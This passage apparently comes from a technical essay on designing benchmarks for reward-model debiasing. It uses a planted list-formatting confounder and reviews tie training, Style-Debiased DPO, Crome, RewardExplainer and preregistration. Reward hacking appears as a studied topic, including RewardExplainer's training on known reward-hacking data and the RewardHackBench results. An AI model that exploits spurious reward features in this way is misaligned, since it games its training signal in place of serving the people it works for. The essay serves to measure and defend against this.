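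*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) gives a further reason for this check. It argues that scores on reward-model benchmarks correlate poorly with the performance of the models trained afterwards, perhaps partly because the benchmarks ignore calibration, meaning whether the sizes of the reward model's scores are right. The mug benchmark can also test calibration, because with 10% of labels flipped, a correct response should score about 2.20 higher than an incorrect one. The paper also cites Frick and colleagues' finding that pessimistic evaluations predict the trained model's performance better than averages do, which favours reporting a and b separately.

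### What a debiasing method is told

A very short program can beat the mug benchmark by deleting every bullet and line break before the text reaches the reward model, in both training and testing. The correlation disappears, so accuracy is the same at every q. This removes all reliance on lists, but only because the program's author knew which confounder the builder had planted. The baseline for any method that receives the same information should be this program, not an ordinary reward model.

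Tie training can receive almost the same information. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues use ties made by editing the planted feature itself. In the mug benchmark, each equivalent tie would pair a correct response containing a list with the same response without one. The builder reserves these pairs to measure reliance on lists, so training on them would spoil that measurement.

A commenter on the tie-training post objects that weakening a correlation by changing the dataset seems "somewhat like cheating". Changing the dataset is a sensible repair for a developer who already knows that a reward model gives higher scores to lists, but as a benchmark result it shows that the repair works once somebody has found the problem.

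The post makes the stronger claim that ties also reduce reliance on features nobody has named, as long as some of the tied pairs happen to differ in them. This would be an advantage over collecting pairs in which the better answer lacks a particular cue, which requires someone to name the cue. The published experiments only partly support this claim. Moya and colleagues write that they built ties by hand or with "simple heuristics based on known spurious features". In their first hotel experiment, ties with a large contrast in the irrelevant fields raised accuracy on the reversed test from 64% to 87%, and ties without much contrast raised it to 77%. The second kind needs less knowledge of the irrelevant fields, but the experimenters still used each hotel's true value to find nearly equal pairs.

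*Style-Debiased DPO* looks for such pairs in existing data. A language model judges whether the rejected answer is factually correct. If it is, the pair differs only in style, and the method trains on it with the preference reversed. Each reversed pair has weight p/(1 − p), where p is the share of pairs with a real factual difference. With two factual pairs and three stylistic ones, p is 2/5 and the weight is 2/3, so the net push towards the winner's style is 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0. The builder doesn't have to identify the stylistic feature, but does need a judge that can assess the facts correctly. The method would gain nothing from the mug benchmark's training pairs, because they all contain a factual difference. The builder would have to add pairs in which both responses are correct.

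*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method for training reward models. A language model called the oracle names the attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy, then writes versions of existing answers that are better or worse on those attributes. Crome also pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie, since neither answers it. For example, if two answers about mugs are paired with a question about volcanoes and only one contains a list, the reward model learns from the tie that the list is worth nothing for that question.

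Crome therefore receives no list of nuisance features, but its oracle supplies knowledge of what people usually mean by quality and could probably solve the mug problems itself. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the oracle, Crome scored 5.3 points higher on the original RewardBench than RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. With the weaker Gemma-3-27B, the lead was 2.6 points. Srivastava and colleagues take the second result as a sign that Crome's strength lies in its causal method, but the lead was only about half as large with the weaker oracle, which suggests that the oracle's knowledge matters too.

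RewardExplainer tries to discover what a particular reward model favours. A language model, the explainer, compares a higher-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one and proposes behaviours that might explain the difference. Another model adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A proposal succeeds if both scores move as predicted, and He and colleagues train the explainer to prefer such proposals. In the best configuration for each of three reward models, 41% to 48% of proposals succeeded.

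To find biases, they apply the explainer to 50 pairs and keep successful proposals from pairs where the reward model disagrees with the human preference. Another language model merges and filters these proposals. They then insert each bias into rejected answers and train the reward model to keep preferring the chosen answers.

However, the explainer is given prior information about likely biases. About a fifth of its training examples come from datasets of known reward hacking, and the prompt that produces its first explanations suggests possible shortcuts, including unnecessary length, formatting, structure, prestige language and confidence. Padding, a polished prestige style and assertive wording, which are three of the six biases that He and colleagues report for one reward model, match these suggestions. The suggestions would also cover list formatting if that were the planted confounder.

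The search for biases could also miss a very strong plant. If the 50 pairs came from data with q = 0.99, there would be a 61% chance that none contradicted the shortcut, compared with 0.5% at q = 0.9. If none did, a reward model that relied entirely on lists would agree with every preference, and the filter would discard the evidence.

He and colleagues include a control that many studies lack, a reward model given as much extra training as the full method, but on ordinary preferences. On RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to reward hacking, this control achieved 60% to 71% of the full method's improvement.

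| Method | What people or other models supply | What the method has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting bullets | The planted feature | Nothing |
| Tie training, Moya and colleagues | An edit that changes the planted feature | The most useful ties |
| *Style-Debiased DPO* | A judge of factual agreement | Pairs that differ only in style |
| Crome, Srivastava and colleagues | An oracle that names and edits the attributes of quality | No explicit search; ties discourage other features |
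| RewardExplainer, He and colleagues | Human preferences, examples of reward hacking and suggested shortcuts | The features that a given reward model favours |

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove that the hidden variables behind genuine quality are identifiable whether or not the learner has a surrogate for the spurious variables. Their proof must rest on assumptions about how the text was generated, because comparisons alone do not identify these variables. A benchmark could run such a method with and without the surrogate and report both scores.

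A further test separates methods that learn what the true reward depends on from methods that discount all formatting. Some prompts ask for a list, and the true reward then depends on having one. The program that deletes bullets fails on these prompts, and so does any method that always ignores lists.

### Withheld plants, fresh draws and preregistration

Keeping the planted feature secret prevents developers from building a method around it only if the training data is also hidden from them. With 10,000 pairs, the share of winners that have a list has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. Even with a weak planted feature (q = 0.55), that share would be ten standard errors above chance, and anyone who counted bullets would find it. The organisers therefore have to keep the data private and run the entrants' code themselves. It is then fair for that code to search for cues automatically,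 because a developer could run the same search on real data.

Keeping the planted confounder secret means that the organisers have to pay for the computing and get other people's code to run. Entrants learn little about why a method failed, and publishing detailed results reveals the confounder, so each one can be used for only one round. Entrants can also guess. If organisers always choose among length, lists and stock phrases, a method that suppresses all three will win without identifying the planted one.

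Crome's evaluation falls between an open and a withheld test. Srivastava and colleagues tested it on reWordBench, which alters answers in 23 ways that should not affect their quality. Crome's training included none of these alterations, and with one base model, Crome did better than the comparison methods on 21 of them. But Srivastava and colleagues knew what the alterations were, because reWordBench was not yet public and they had to rebuild it from its paper and from correspondence with its authors.

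To make guessing harder, a program can randomly choose the feature from a large family, the value of q, and whether the feature goes with correct or incorrect responses for each round. The last choice matters because a method that always penalises lists looks good if lists went with correct responses in training, but fails if they went with incorrect ones, since the reversed test then puts lists on correct responses.

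Drawing new samples does not remove a flaw in the generator, which is why sorting by variance worked on many random causal graphs. If the program always wrote the incorrect mug answer in slightly longer sentences, every new sample would have the same flaw. The checks on crude baselines have to run again whenever the generator changes.

Averaging over plants also takes many training runs. If a method's gain varies between plants with a standard deviation of 8 points, the average over five plants has a standard error of 3.6 points, and the average over twenty has a standard error of 1.8. Twenty plants at two strengths with three training runs each would require 120 reward models per method, not counting policy training. Poinsot and colleagues call for this kind of thorough testing in causal inference but acknowledge that some researchers cannot afford it.

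Preregistration means publishing the main choices before seeing any results. For the mug benchmark, these are the values of q, the family of features, the number of runs, the main score and the comparison methods. Without preregistration, a researcher can try several designs and report only the one with the best result. If a method has no real advantage and each measured difference has a standard error of 2 points, the best of ten independent designs will still show a gain of about 3 points on average.

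Choosing a method requires the same discipline. Srivastava and colleagues compared several ways of making ties, and the one that performed best on RewardBench did not perform best on reWordBench. Picking the best method separately for each benchmark would overstate the performance a developer could expect from any single method.

Preregistration can lock in a mistake. A builder may discover only after publishing the plan that ordinary reward models cannot solve the problems at q = 0.5. A pilot study, using plants and prompts that the builder later discards, will catch most such mistakes. For the rest, the builder can change the plan openly and report the results under both versions.
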